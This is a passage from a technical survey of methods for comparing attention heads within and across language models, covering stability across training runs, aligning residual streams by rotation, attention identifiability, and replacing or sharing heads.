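|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

The negative correlation makes sense, because an induction head has to recognise a token wherever it last occurred, and a strong dependence on distance would interfere with this. Bento concludes that a low ρ is necessary for induction but not sufficient. It is clearly not sufficient, since about 300 of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads are in the lowest 30% by ρ, and most of them are not among the ten strongest induction heads. The claim that it is necessary is less certain, because it depends on ten heads per model and, in Mistral, on a generous definition of "low".

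A high ρ shows only that a head could respond strongly to distance; the inputs may never make it do so. Bento tested a practical use of ρ with YaRN, a method that changes RoPE's rotation rates so that a model can read longer texts. On short texts, applying YaRN only to the half of Mistral's heads with the highest ρ raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 7.63 to 12.92, while applying it to all heads raised perplexity to 19.37. Changing only half the heads would probably raise perplexity less whichever half was chosen, so the test needs a comparison with a random half, which is missing.

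None of these results measures whether two particular heads are similar. Two heads can both have a ρ near zero while one matches names and the other matches punctuation. A large difference in ρ is more informative because it means the two heads' circuits vary with distance to different degrees. Even then, their attention patterns could agree on texts where the part that varies with distance has little effect.

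### Concentrated and spread-out spectra

Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomy-of-Heads*, use the singular values of W_QK to predict whether a head needs to attend to distant tokens. They divide each singular value by the total to get proportions p_k, and then compute the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−sum over k of p_k log p_k)

The effective rank is 1 if only one singular value is nonzero, and 64 if 64 are nonzero and equal. In the earlier example, where one singular value is 10 and the other 63 are 1, it is about 53, so it can stay high even when one direction holds most of the sum of squares.

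In Qwen2.5-7B, heads with a low effective rank tended to attend further back. The ranking of heads by average attention distance changed little as the text grew from 4,000 to 100,000 tokens, so this distance appears to be a fairly stable property of each head. Yang and colleagues suggest that a few strong pairs of directions let a head search the whole text for specific content. They call such heads "retrieval heads" and use "streaming heads" for those that attend mostly to the sink and to recent tokens.

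They then tested the prediction by intervening in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They hid a passkey in a text of about 32,000 tokens and let more and more heads attend only to the first 128 and the last 256 tokens. When they restricted the heads with the lowest effective rank first, the model quickly lost the ability to retrieve the passkey. Starting with the highest-rank heads had little effect, and a random order gave results in between. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the model needs the low-rank heads' access to distant tokens for this task. But passkey retrieval is a narrow task, and a head may need distant tokens for reasons it does not test.

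The effective rank comes from the product W_Q^T W_K without RoPE, although Yang and colleagues report that including RoPE gives a very similar ranking of the heads. Like any summary of the singular values, the effective rank does not show which features a head reads.

### Predicting attention in the first layer

Attention patterns are easiest to derive from weights in the first layer, because its inputs are known exactly. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) splits each first-layer attention score in GPT-2 into six terms. Four are the combinations of token and position described earlier. The other two come from the query bias, one for the key's token and one for its position. Every term includes LayerNorm's division.

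Kamoda and colleagues used the term that compares tokens to look for heads that join the pieces of split words and names. For the query token "iens", the highest-scoring key token in heads 4 and 7 was "sap", as in "sapiens". For "Jackson", the highest-scoring key tokens in head 7 were "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". The researchers then measured how well each head's term ranks such partners above other tokens, where 0.5 is chance. Head 7 scored 0.88, head 11 0.81, head 1 0.40 and head 5 0.29. Heads 1 and 5 are the two first-layer duplicate-token heads in the GPT-2 test above, so the weights alone distinguish them from a head that joins words.

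The researchers also predicted attention from the position terms alone. The prediction matched attention on real text for head 7 but not for head 1, whose much larger token term outweighs position. Comparing only the position terms could therefore make these two heads look more alike than their attention patterns are. With all six terms and the exact tokens, one can calculate the full attention pattern of a first-layer head. For heads in later layers, one first has to run the model to get the head's input.

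## How can heads from different models be compared?

Two models trained with the same architecture and data can predict text about equally well but store their features in different directions of the residual stream, because each starts from different random weights. The direction for names in one model may stand for something else in the other. A head's position within its layer is also arbitrary, as Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, so there is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same thing in both models.

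### Why the entries of two QK matrices do not correspond

Suppose we swap the first two coordinates of a model's residual stream, in the embeddings and in every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it. The model's outputs stay the same. But a head with W_QK = e1 e2^T before the swap has W_QK = e2 e1^T afterwards, and the Frobenius cosine of the two matrices is 0.

Any rotation G of the residual stream also leaves the attention scores unchanged. Once the normalisation gains are folded into the weights, every vector x becomes G x and every QK matrix becomes G W_QK G^T, so the rotations cancel in the scores. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that the model's outputs stay the same too. With LayerNorm, G must also preserve the all-ones direction. Multiplying W_Q and W_K together removes the freedom to change basis inside a single head, but not the freedom to rotate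 the residual stream, which all the heads of a model share.

Training might still pull separate runs towards a common basis. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) considers whether residual connections could do this, but suggests that they would align the basis with the random transformations in the early layers. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) estimated the rotation between separately trained models and found its angles spread almost evenly around the circle, which suggests that the models' bases had little in common.

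Attention patterns avoid this problem because the entry A_ij refers to the same two tokens in every model that tokenizes the text the same way. Only the order of the heads remains unknown.

### Matching heads by their patterns

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* uses this fact to measure how consistently a head reappears when the model is trained again. The researchers choose one run as the anchor. For each prompt, they flatten the patterns of an anchor head h and a head h' in another run, and take the cosine. They average the cosines over all prompts, keep the highest average among the heads in the same layer of the other run, and then average these best matches over all the other runs:

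stability(h) = average over runs of [maximum over h' of (average over prompts of cos(A_h, A_h'))]

Taking the maximum makes the order of the heads irrelevant, but it does not pair the heads one to one. Suppose the anchor has heads A1 and A2, and another run has B1 and B2:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Both anchor heads match B1 best, so their average stability is 0.85. With B's run as the anchor, the best matches score 0.9 and 0.5. Their average is 0.70, the same as for the best one-to-one pairing. A high stability score therefore means that each anchor head has a similar head in the other run, but several anchor heads may share the same one.

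The study covers 26 model configurations. Twenty-four are small models with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLPs, trained with either Adam or AdamW. The other two are GPT-2 small trained with each optimiser. The researchers trained every small configuration 50 times on 2 billion tokens and each version of GPT-2 small 5 times on 9 billion tokens, for a total of 1,210 models. Most of the comparisons used 100 varied prompts of about 15 to 80 tokens.

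In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. The least stable layer was usually near the middle in the 8- and 12-layer models, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores slightly, as expected with more candidates. Most heads still matched a head at a similar depth, but the matches for middle-layer heads were more spread out.

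The gap between layers was somewhat larger in models with 8 heads per layer than in models with 16. The number of candidates may also affect this result, because a head in a 16-head layer has twice as many possible matches, which could raise the lowest scores even if the runs were no more alike.

### How much could the mask and sinks explain?

The causal mask alone cannot produce a stability of 1.0. For two unrelated heads that each attend to one random token per row, the expected cosine is 0.22 on a 15-token text and 0.06 on an 80-token text. But the cosine can be close to 1 if both heads spread their attention evenly or share a sink. The published training configuration places a start token before each prompt by default, which provides a natural sink.

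The study compares each head with the others in its own layer, which could serve as a baseline. Heads are most alike in the early and late layers and most distinct in the middle, and stability follows the same pattern. If all the heads in a layer look alike, any of them is a good match for any head in another run, so a high score does not show that particular heads reappear.

One possible correction is to subtract the average similarity to all the candidates from the best match, and divide by one minus that average. For example, suppose the first layer had a best match of 0.97 and an average of 0.95, while the middle layer had 0.70 and 0.40. The corrected values would be 0.4 and 0.5, so the middle layer would score higher. These averages are invented, and the first layer may in fact be more consistent, since its heads in every run read only tokens and positions, but we can't tell which layer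 is more consistent from the raw scores alone.

Prompt length is more clearly connected to the mask. The researchers cut 20 texts to lengths between 5 and 50 words, and stability fell sharply as the texts got longer, especially in the middle layers. They attribute this to more variable interactions between tokens, but the mask should also make stability fall with length, and more steeply where heads agree less. Suppose two matched heads agree on 60% of rows at every length and attend to unrelated single tokens in the rest. With one token per word, their expected cosine similarity is 0.78 for 5 words and 0.64 for 50, because chance agreement is more common on short texts. If they agree on 90% of rows, it falls only from 0.95 to 0.91.

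One can separate the two explanations without running the models on shorter texts, because in a causal model the pattern on the first 5 words is the top-left corner of the pattern on all 50. The test is to compare the heads row by row on the full text, subtract the chance level for each row, and check whether agreement still falls.

### Query norms and weight decay

Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between the norm of W_Q and stability was negative in 25 of the 26 configurations, but eight of the 26 have only two layers, and a correlation computed from two points is always 1 or −1. In the other 18, it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. The norm of W_Q can also change while the circuit stays the same.

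AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, made heads more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLPs. The gain was small in shallow models with MLPs. Prediction quality was usually almost the same as with Adam. The researchers conclude that weight decay makes circuits more consistent across runs.

Another explanation is that weight decay makes attention less concentrated. Suppose two heads each give a score of 4 to a different one of ten tokens and 0 to the rest. The cosine between their attention rows is 0.04. If the score is 1 instead of 4, the cosine is 0.82, although the heads still prefer different tokens. The study found that AdamW reduced the size of the heads' outputs, but this does not show whether it also made their attention more even. Comparing log ratios of attention weights, or first rescaling each head's scores to the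 same spread, would help distinguish the two explanations.

The residual stream appeared more consistent across runs than the heads in every configuration. However, the researchers measured its consistency with CKA, whose values are not on the same scale as cosines between patterns. *FNF* (2026), which presents a method for detecting whether one model derives from another, reports high CKA values even for clearly unrelated models. The residual stream's higher value could therefore be a result of using CKA.

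### Aligning the residual streams first

Researchers who merge models also need to find corresponding weights, because averaging two models' weights works poorly if their features are in different places. Theus and colleagues therefore estimate a rotation between the two residual streams before matching heads. Let the columns of E_A and E_B be corresponding vectors in models A and B, such as the embeddings of the same tokens. The best rotation (or reflection) G minimises

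‖E_A − G E_B‖_F

If the singular value decomposition of E_A E_B^T is U Σ V^T, the solution is G = U V^T. The cost of matching head i in model A with head j in model B is then

‖W_QK,i − G W'_QK,j G^T‖_F² + ‖W_OV,i − G W'_OV,j G^T‖_F²

where the primes mark the matrices of model B. An assignment algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the lowest total cost in each layer. To compare only where heads attend, one can keep the first term or replace it with a Frobenius cosine.

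Besides the embeddings, the estimate of G can use all the matrices that read from or write to the residual stream. But these matrices only correspond once the heads and MLP neurons are in the right order, and finding that order depends on G. Li and Shen note that one can repeat the two steps, ordering the heads and neurons and then estimating G again.

Rotations seem necessary here, rather than just reordering the coordinates. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) tried reordering the residual coordinates of BERT models trained from different seeds. Merging only the weights connected to the residual stream raised the loss by 4.95 without reordering, and by 7.3 to 9.4 with the orders the method found.

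Theus and colleagues merged two small GPT-2-style models with 6 layers and 8 heads per layer. Along the straight line between the two models' weights, the loss rose by up to 4.35 without alignment and 1.57 after aligning the models by matching their weights. Training the alignment to lower the loss reduced the maximum rise to 0.41. This training refined the alignment's rotation but left the order of the heads essentially unchanged, which is some evidence that the original matching was sensible.

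The results for larger models are less encouraging. Li and Shen aligned pairs of Pythia models, one trained on the original data and the other on the same data without duplicates. Weight matching reduced the barrier only from 6.28 to 6.04 for the 160-million-parameter pair, and increased it from 4.99 to 5.65 for the 410-million-parameter pair. Training the alignment on both sides reduced these barriers to 0.18 and 0.37. Li and Shen report that also training the order of the heads did not change any of the matches, but they found such orders hard to optimise, so this is weak evidence that the matches were right.

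A low barrier is indirect evidence about query-key circuits. For the 160-million-parameter pair, the barrier stayed at 0.18 when Li and Shen left out the adjustment inside each head's queries and keys, but doubled to 0.37 when they left out the adjustment for values and outputs. Their matching cost also uses the plain product W_Q^T W_K. Because Pythia uses RoPE, this product compares the heads only for the case where the query and key are at the same position.

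### Where a single rotation fails

This method assumes that one rotation, G, relates the two residual streams at every depth. If G is estimated mainly from token embeddings, it may be accurate in the first layer but less accurate in later ones, where heads also read features written by earlier heads and MLPs. No rotation can fully align the two models if they have learned different features, or the same features at different angles to each other.

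Small errors in G matter because it appears on both sides of the QK matrix. If a head has W_QK = e1 e1^T and the rotation misplaces e1 by 45 degrees, the Frobenius cosine with an otherwise identical head is only 0.5. When Theus and colleagues trained the rotation, most of the corrections were within 45 degrees. They describe these corrections as minor. The corrections were too small to change the matching, but they could still affect the reported similarity between two heads.

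The baseline also differs from the one for heads within a model. A random rotation G gives an average cosine of zero for some pairs of heads, but not for two heads that both match features with themselves. If each head matches 64 perpendicular features with themselves, all equally strongly, in a 512-dimensional stream, the average is 64/512, or 0.125. Repeating the comparison with random rotations would give the right baseline for each pair.

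For later layers, it may be better to avoid the rotation. The weighted product from earlier, tr(E[q q'^T] E[k' k^T]), uses only the two heads' queries and keys at the same positions in the same text. So q and k can come from one model and q' and k' from another, even if the models' residual streams or heads differ in dimension. The measure has the same limits as it does within one model, and it would first need testing on known pairs of heads.

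### Comparing token-to-token tables

If two models have the same vocabulary, their tables W_E^T W_QK W_E have the same rows and columns. Rotating a model's residual stream changes W_E to G W_E and W_QK to G W_QK G^T, so the rotations cancel and the table stays the same. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) applies this idea more broadly by expressing a model's weights in terms of tokens, and uses this method to align the layers of two BERT models trained from different seeds.

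One can compare two tables without writing out their billions of entries. If M = W_E W_E'^T, where W_E' is the second model's embedding matrix, the sum of the products of corresponding entries is

tr(W_QK^T M W'_QK M^T)

Applying the same formula to each table paired with itself gives the norms needed for a cosine. This cosine treats rare and common tokens equally, so weighting them by frequency may help. One should also subtract the mean key embedding from every column of each key-side embedding matrix, as for the weighted cosine.

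As within one model, these tables leave out position and become less reliable after the first layer, where heads no longer read plain embeddings. For two induction heads, a better comparison includes the copying step:

W_E^T W_QK W_OV W_E

where W_OV belongs to the previous-token head that each depends on. This table is unaffected by rotations too, but one first has to identify the previous-token head in each model, and several heads may share the job.

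Some quantities can be compared without a shared vocabulary or an alignment, because rotations do not change them. *SELF* (2025) compares the singular values and eigenvalues of each layer's W_Q^T W_K to detect copied or modified models. Such values can help rule out a match between two heads but cannot establish one. Rotations also leave composition scores unchanged, so one can check whether two heads depend on similar partners in their own models.

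### Different tokenisers

If two models split a text into different tokens, their attention patterns have different rows and columns. To compare them, Wu and colleagues converted patterns between tokens into patterns between words. They summed the attention to a word's tokens and averaged the attention from them, so each row still sums to 1.

Merging tokens makes the patterns the same size, but it can change what they appear to show. Suppose one tokeniser splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and another keeps it whole. In the text "Mr. Dursley, Mrs. Dursley", a previous-token head in the first model attends from "D" to the full stop, from "urs" to "D" and from "ley" to "urs". After merging, "Dursley" gives a third of its attention to the full stop and two-thirds to itself. In the second model, a previous-token head gives all its attention from "Dursley" to the full stop, so the cosine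 between the two rows for "Dursley" is only 0.45.

An induction head can match the wrong kind of head in another model. In the first model, the induction head attends from the pieces of the second "Dursley" to "urs" and "ley" in the first "Dursley" and to the comma after it. Merging the pieces into one word gives a row with two-thirds of its attention on the first "Dursley" and a third on the comma. In the second model, the induction head attends only to the comma, and a duplicate-token head attends only to the first "Dursley". The first model's induction head has a cosine of 0.45 with the second model's induction head and 0.89 with its duplicate-token head.

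Wu and colleagues found that the patterns of GPT-2's layers resembled those of the bottom layers of BERT-large. It is hard to take this as evidence that the models have corresponding heads, because their tokenisers, special tokens and masks all differ. It is safer to test heads on words that both tokenisers keep whole and leave out the rows for split words. But this misses behaviour involving pieces of words, such as how some first-layer GPT-2 heads join them.

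### What "the same head" means in another model

Trott lists five ways in which components of different models can correspond. They can have the same function, be at a similar depth, develop at a similar point in training, interact with similar components, or occupy the same region of weight space. The methods above test different parts of this list:

| Method | What the models need in common | What a close match means |
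|---|---|---|
| Patterns on the same text | Tokeniser, or words as a substitute | The heads attend to the same tokens on those texts |
| QK matrices after alignment | Features related by a rotation | The heads give similar scores to corresponding features |
| Token-to-token tables | Vocabulary | The heads give similar scores to pairs of plain token embeddings |
| Composition scores | Comparable partner heads | The heads depend on similar earlier heads |

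Heads in different models can develop similar attention patterns at similar times but in different layers. Trott measured each head's average attention to the previous token on English stories, at 16 points in nine training runs of each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. Strong previous-token attention usually appeared after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens, and training step alone explained 95% of the variation in each model's highest score. The layer containing the strongest head varied much more between runs. Because the highest score can belong to a different head at each point, this result shows that models reliably develop some previous-token head, but it doesn't show that a particular head follows the same course in each run.

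Induction heads in different models can more plausibly be called the same, because they are defined by the same behaviour, depend on previous-token heads, and appear at a similar time in training and at a similar relative depth. The evidence is much weaker for an ordinary middle-layer head with a best match of 0.70. Its match is only the most similar of the available candidates, and may still attend to different tokens on many texts or read different features.

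## Do similar heads do the same job, and can one replace the other?

A head affects the rest of the model only through what it adds to the residual stream, which depends on both its output-value (OV) circuit and where it attends. Two heads with the same attention pattern can therefore have opposite effects, and heads can have the same effect despite attending differently. The most direct test of whether one head can replace another is to swap it in and measure what changes.

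### Same attention, opposite outputs

GPT-2 small's name movers and negative name movers are a well-documented example. On the "Mary and John" sentences, the three name movers (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) give the correct name an average of 59% of their attention from the last token. To see what these heads write, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, just after the first MLP, and multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and then the unembedding matrix. For each name mover, the name was among the five highest logits in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they repeated the test on the two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, with the sign of the OV matrix reversed, the name was among the top five in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues describe the two types as having the same properties except for the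 sign of what they write.

Some measures of weight similarity don't detect this difference. If one head's OV matrix is the negative of another's, the Frobenius cosine of the two matrices is −1. The projection kernel is still at its maximum for both the value and the output weights, because changing the sign doesn't change the subspaces. If two such heads are in the same layer and have the same attention pattern, their outputs cancel, so removing both changes nothing, but removing only one can change the prediction a great deal.

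The two types of head also attend to names for different reasons. L10H7 attends to tokens that the model is already predicting, so disabling the name movers makes it attend to the name less, as *Copy Suppression* found. Backup name movers, by contrast, attend to the name more once the name movers stop copying it. Two heads that both attend to names on ordinary text can therefore respond to the same intervention in opposite ways.

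When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, the gap between the logits of the two names fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. *Copy Suppression* attributes 39% of the compensation to the negative heads, which had less to suppress, and much of the rest came from backup heads. The backup heads mostly do not do the name movers' job while the name movers are working, so attention patterns recorded in an ordinary run can understate how well the backup heads could replace them.

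Induction heads also have a negative counterpart, anti-induction heads, which attend to the same tokens but lower those tokens' logits. In GPT-2 small, L10H7 has the strongest anti-induction behaviour and the strongest copy suppression. Attention patterns on repeated random tokens cannot distinguish the two types of head, but the output condition in Olsson and colleagues' definition of induction heads can.

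### Different attention, same output

The opposite case arises because a head's value vectors have few dimensions. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, asked whether one can recover a head's attention weights from its output on a given text. Let v_j = W_OV x_j be the vector that the head would write if it attended only to token j. Its output at position i is then the sum over j of A_ij v_j. Adding numbers c_1, …, c_n to the weights in row i leaves this output unchanged if

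sum over j of c_j v_j = 0 and sum over j of c_j = 0

The second condition keeps the weights summing to 1. Because the vectors v_j span at most d_h dimensions, the two conditions give at most d_h + 1 equations in n unknowns, so nonzero solutions always exist if n is greater than d_h + 1. Softmax weights are all positive, and they stay positive after adding a small enough multiple of a solution. With d_h = 64, other weights with the same output therefore exist for any text of at least 66 tokens. In a model with a causal mask, they exist for every row from the 66th onwards. In the last row of a 1,000-token text, the weights can change in at least 935 independent directions without affecting the output.

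Very different attention weights can give the same output. Suppose a head writes along a single direction, with values 0, 1 and 2 for three tokens. The attention weights (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) and (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) both give an output of 1, but their cosine similarity is only 0.23.

An exception is when this head gives all its attention to the first token, because no other weights produce its output of 0. Brunner and colleagues note that concentrated attention generally leaves little room for other weights that give the same output, because a weight close to zero can hardly fall further. The result therefore matters less for an induction head that concentrates its attention than for one that spreads it widely.

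Brunner and colleagues also propose removing the part of each attention row that has no effect on the output, and they call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, it was identical to ordinary attention on texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and the correlation between the two fell as texts got longer. Effective attention lacked the large peak on separator tokens that ordinary attention showed in the middle layers, which fits the earlier suggestion that heads attend to separators when their usual function does not apply. However, effective attention can be negative, so it is not an alternative pattern that the head could have produced.

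Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the proof allows weights that no head could produce. A head's scores are dot products of queries and keys, so the matrix of scores has rank at most d_h. A head can therefore produce an alternative pattern only if taking the pattern's logarithm and adding some constant to each row can give a matrix of rank at most d_h. They trained a one-layer classifier on film reviews and constructed 1,000 alternative patterns for each of a set of reviews 66 to 128 tokens long. Every alternative pattern required a score matrix of rank above 64, the head's limit.

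This shows that a real head can't produce most of Brunner and colleagues' alternatives, but it doesn't rule out all of them. The experiment drew alternatives at random, and patterns with low-rank scores are so rare among them that it would be very unlikely to find one. Bhardwaj and colleagues only postulate that smaller keys make attention more identifiable.

Some alternatives satisfy the constraint. Suppose a word occurs twice in a text, and a head's keys for the two occurrences differ because of their positions while its value vectors are the same. In a model without a causal mask, swapping the two keys swaps two columns of the attention pattern but doesn't change the rank of the scores or the output at any position. So one head could attend to the first occurrence and another to the second, and both could write the same output.

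The constraint also applies to the matrix as a whole, so it does not limit the weights when only one position matters, such as the last token of a prompt. If the input vectors are linearly independent, a single coordinate of the queries and keys is enough to give one row any positive weights. Brunner and colleagues' result holds in full for that row.

Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest making attention weights identifiable by giving value vectors as many dimensions as the residual stream. In their 512-dimensional classifier, this made the weights unique for texts of up to about 380 tokens. When keys were small, accuracy on ten classification datasets was similar to the usual design's. These were one-layer classifiers, so the result may not extend to large language models.

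This is consistent with the earlier theorem that a layer's outputs on all inputs determine its QK matrices, because a difference in attention that the value vectors cancel on one text will usually affect the output on another. The part of the 2019 result that still holds is that a low similarity between two patterns on a text does not prove that the difference matters there. Testing that requires applying both patterns to the same value vectors and comparing the outputs.

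### Replacement tests

That is what the simplest replacement test does. One records the pattern of a donor head and uses it in place of the pattern of a recipient head, which keeps its own values and outputs. If A is the recipient's pattern, A' is the donor's and W_OV belongs to the recipient, its output at position i changes by

sum over j of (A'_ij − A_ij) W_OV x_j

One head's attention pattern can work as a replacement for another's even when the reverse swap fails. Suppose head 1 has the attention row (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) and head 2 has the row (0.245, 0.665, 0.090). If head 2 writes 1, 1 and 0 for the three tokens, its output is 0.910 with either row. If head 1 writes 1, 0 and 0, its output falls from 0.665 to 0.245 when it gets head 2's row.

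One can also transplant the donor's weights and let the recipient compute a new pattern from its own inputs. This requires moving W_Q and W_K together, along with any query and key biases, because each head has its own internal coordinates. The different substitutions isolate different things:

| What the recipient gets from the donor | What the test isolates |
|---|---|
| Attention pattern | Whether the difference in attention matters for what the recipient writes |
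| Query and key weights | Whether the donor's QK circuit works on the recipient's inputs |
| Value and output weights | Whether the two heads write the same thing from the same tokens |
| All four weight matrices | Whether the donor can do the recipient's whole job |

Within a layer, transplanting the pattern and transplanting the query and key weights are the same test, because both heads read the same vectors. Across layers, the two can give opposite results. In the earlier example of the same toy head in two layers, the QK matrices are equal, so transplanting the weights changes nothing, but transplanting the earlier layer's pattern reduces the later head's attention to the second token from 0.705 to 0.245. If two heads match the same feature but their layers store it in different directions, the heads' patterns are interchangeable even though their query and key weights are not. Transplanting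 weights between layers also requires accounting for the layers' different normalisation gains.

If two heads in the same layer have identical patterns, the model can compute the pattern once and use it for both without error. Merging them into one head is harder, because the sum of their OV matrices can have rank up to 2d_h, while the OV matrix of a usual-sized head has rank at most d_h. The OV matrices of heads in different layers can't be summed this way, because they act on different vectors and any layers in between receive the earlier head's output but not the later one's.

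A change in the recipient's output after the replacement shows a local difference, which may not affect later layers. A change in the model's loss shows whether the difference matters for prediction, but other heads may compensate for it, as they did when Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers. Holding the later heads' outputs fixed while measuring the effect on the logits prevents this compensation. The result also needs a baseline, such as replacing the recipient's pattern with even attention or a randomly chosen head's pattern. If those do no harm either, a successful replacement is weak evidence that the donor does the same job.

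*Copy Suppression* separates attention from output in a similar way for L10H7, but it replaces the head with a description of that head instead of with another head. In one test, the researchers kept the head's contributions only from the 5% of tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. In another, they kept only the part of each contribution that lowered the logit of the attended token. Of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions, 95.2% remained under the first restriction, 81.1% under the second and 76.9% under both. The first test kept the head's own attention weights on the selected tokens, so it did not check whether the description could predict those weights.

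### Using one layer's patterns in the next

Mu, Wu and colleagues (2024) also tested replacement in *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Large Language Models*, the comparison of neighbouring layers discussed earlier. They replaced each layer's attention patterns in LLaMA3-8B with those of the layer before it, one layer at a time. As a baseline, they replaced them with even attention over all positions.

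In the shallow layers, performance could collapse when a layer's attention patterns were replaced with either the previous layer's patterns or evenly spread attention. As the test moved to deeper layers, performance recovered sooner with the previous layer's patterns than with evenly spread attention. In the deepest layers, evenly spread attention did little harm. To keep 90% of its original performance, the model needed accurate attention only in the shallow layers for questions about everyday physical situations, in the first half of the layers for exam questions, and in most layers for math word problems.

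The test is only informative about similarity where the two replacements differ, so the shallow and middle layers are more useful than the deep ones. Heads are also more replaceable than the experiment suggests, because it paired them by their number within the layer, which is close to pairing them at random. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence was about 0.2 for these pairs, but less than 0.1 in most layers for the best matches.

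The damage adds up when several layers use borrowed patterns. With direct sharing in the ten layers where it did the least harm, LLaMA3-8B kept 90% of its average benchmark score, but its accuracy on math word problems fell from 51.7% to 26.2%. With sharing in 17 layers, it kept only 51% of its average score.

The researchers' own method, LISA, improves on this. A small network mixes the previous layer's scores across heads so that each head can receive a suitable combination. A second set of queries and keys, with 20 dimensions instead of 128, then corrects the remaining error. The model kept 97% of its average score with LISA in 17 of its 32 layers, and 89% with LISA in 27. LISA's added parts were trained on 4.2 billion tokens, whereas direct sharing adds nothing to train, so the difference between their results doesn't measure how much matching the heads helps by itself.

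Mu and colleagues also trained a 12-layer model from scratch with shared patterns in two-thirds of its layers, and reported no loss in performance. This suggests that a model of that size does not need a separate pattern in every layer. The result does not show that the heads of an ordinary trained model are interchangeable, because the shared-pattern model could learn value and output weights to suit those patterns.

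### Sharing weights between heads

Cao and colleagues share weights instead of patterns. Their DirectShare method pairs each head with the head in an earlier layer that has the most similar query and key weights. It then ranks these pairs and makes the most similar ones use the same query, key and value weights, without any retraining. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 2 on MMLU, a test of four-option exam questions where guessing gives 25%:

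| Attention weights shared | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.69% | 55.81% |
| 10% | 43.43% | 52.81% |
| 30% | 26.53% | 30.79% |

Sharing 10% lowers accuracy much less than two other ways of saving the same number of parameters. LLM-Pruner, which removes groups of connected weights, lowered the 7B model's accuracy to 38.11%, and removing the smallest weights lowered it to 28.20%. At 30%, all three methods left the 7B model's accuracy close to chance.

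The paper also reports that the 7B model kept 99.51% of its performance on five reasoning benchmarks when it shared 30% of its attention weights. This is weak evidence that the heads were replaceable, since the original model already scored close to chance. It scored about 33% on the two tasks with three possible answers, and between 50% and 55% on the three tasks with two.

We can't attribute the drop in MMLU accuracy to the query-key circuits alone, because DirectShare matches heads by their query and key weights but also replaces their values, which may be quite different. The problem is worse if each head keeps its own output matrix, because the internal coordinates of values are as arbitrary as those of queries and keys. One head's W_O and another's W_V therefore need not form a sensible OV matrix, even if the two heads have identical OV circuits. DirectShare also shares weights only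 between heads in different layers, so the heads in each pair receive different inputs.

One of Cao and colleagues' comparisons fits this explanation. In Baichuan2-7B, they chose separate partners for a head's query, key and value weights, so its query weights could come from one head and its key weights from another. Performance fell much faster than when all three came from the same head. When the query and key matrices come from heads with different internal coordinates, their product can be unlike the original W_QK even if each matrix resembles the one it replaces.

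Training can recover some of the accuracy lost by sharing weights. In a variant called PostShare, Cao and colleagues trained the 7B model for half an epoch on Wikipedia before sharing, with a penalty that pulled the weights of each chosen pair together. With 30% sharing, MMLU accuracy was 33.36%, compared with 26.53% without this training. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, was 66.57%, compared with 54.43%. These results measure how well the heads can adapt to shared weights, so they are weaker evidence about whether the heads were similar to begin with.

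### Grouping heads to share keys

Converting a trained model to grouped-query attention doesn't require one head to fully replace another, because each head keeps its own queries. Jin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them*, recorded the keys and values of LLaMA2-7B's heads on 128 texts of 2,048 tokens. For most pairs of heads in a layer, the vectors for the same token were almost orthogonal, but rotating one head's vectors to match the other's raised their cosine similarity substantially.

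Rotating a head's values in any way leaves the model's outputs unchanged if the output matrix undoes the rotation. Keys can also be rotated without changing the outputs, but RoPE limits them to rotations within each frequency plane. The low cosines before rotation therefore came partly from arbitrary coordinates. The higher cosines after rotation may overstate how much the heads have in common. For example, if each head's keys have a large average vector, a rotation can raise the cosine just by lining up the averages.

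Jin and colleagues then searched for the groups with the highest total similarity, aligned the heads in each group, and gradually replaced their separate key and value matrices with shared ones during further training. They report an acceptable loss of performance after removing up to 87.5% of LLaMA2-7B's key and value heads, which leaves 4 of 32 in each layer.

Heads grouped by similar keys need not have similar attention patterns. For example, two heads with identical keys and opposite queries give every token opposite scores, but they can share a key matrix without any loss. Key similarity is therefore a sensible way to choose which heads should share keys to save memory, but a poor way to decide whether two heads do the same job.

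Newer methods also group heads by similarity. *GQLA* (2026) starts from models with multi-head latent attention, which store one compressed vector per token and compute every head's keys and values from it. It starts each group with the most similar pair of unassigned heads and adds others until the group is full. Reordering the heads leaves the model's attention unchanged, and the loss comes only from compressing each group afterward. *GQLA* cautions that maximizing similarity between pairs is not the same as finding groups that compress well as a whole. Jin and colleagues make a similar point about their own grouping method, which they chose partly to save computation.

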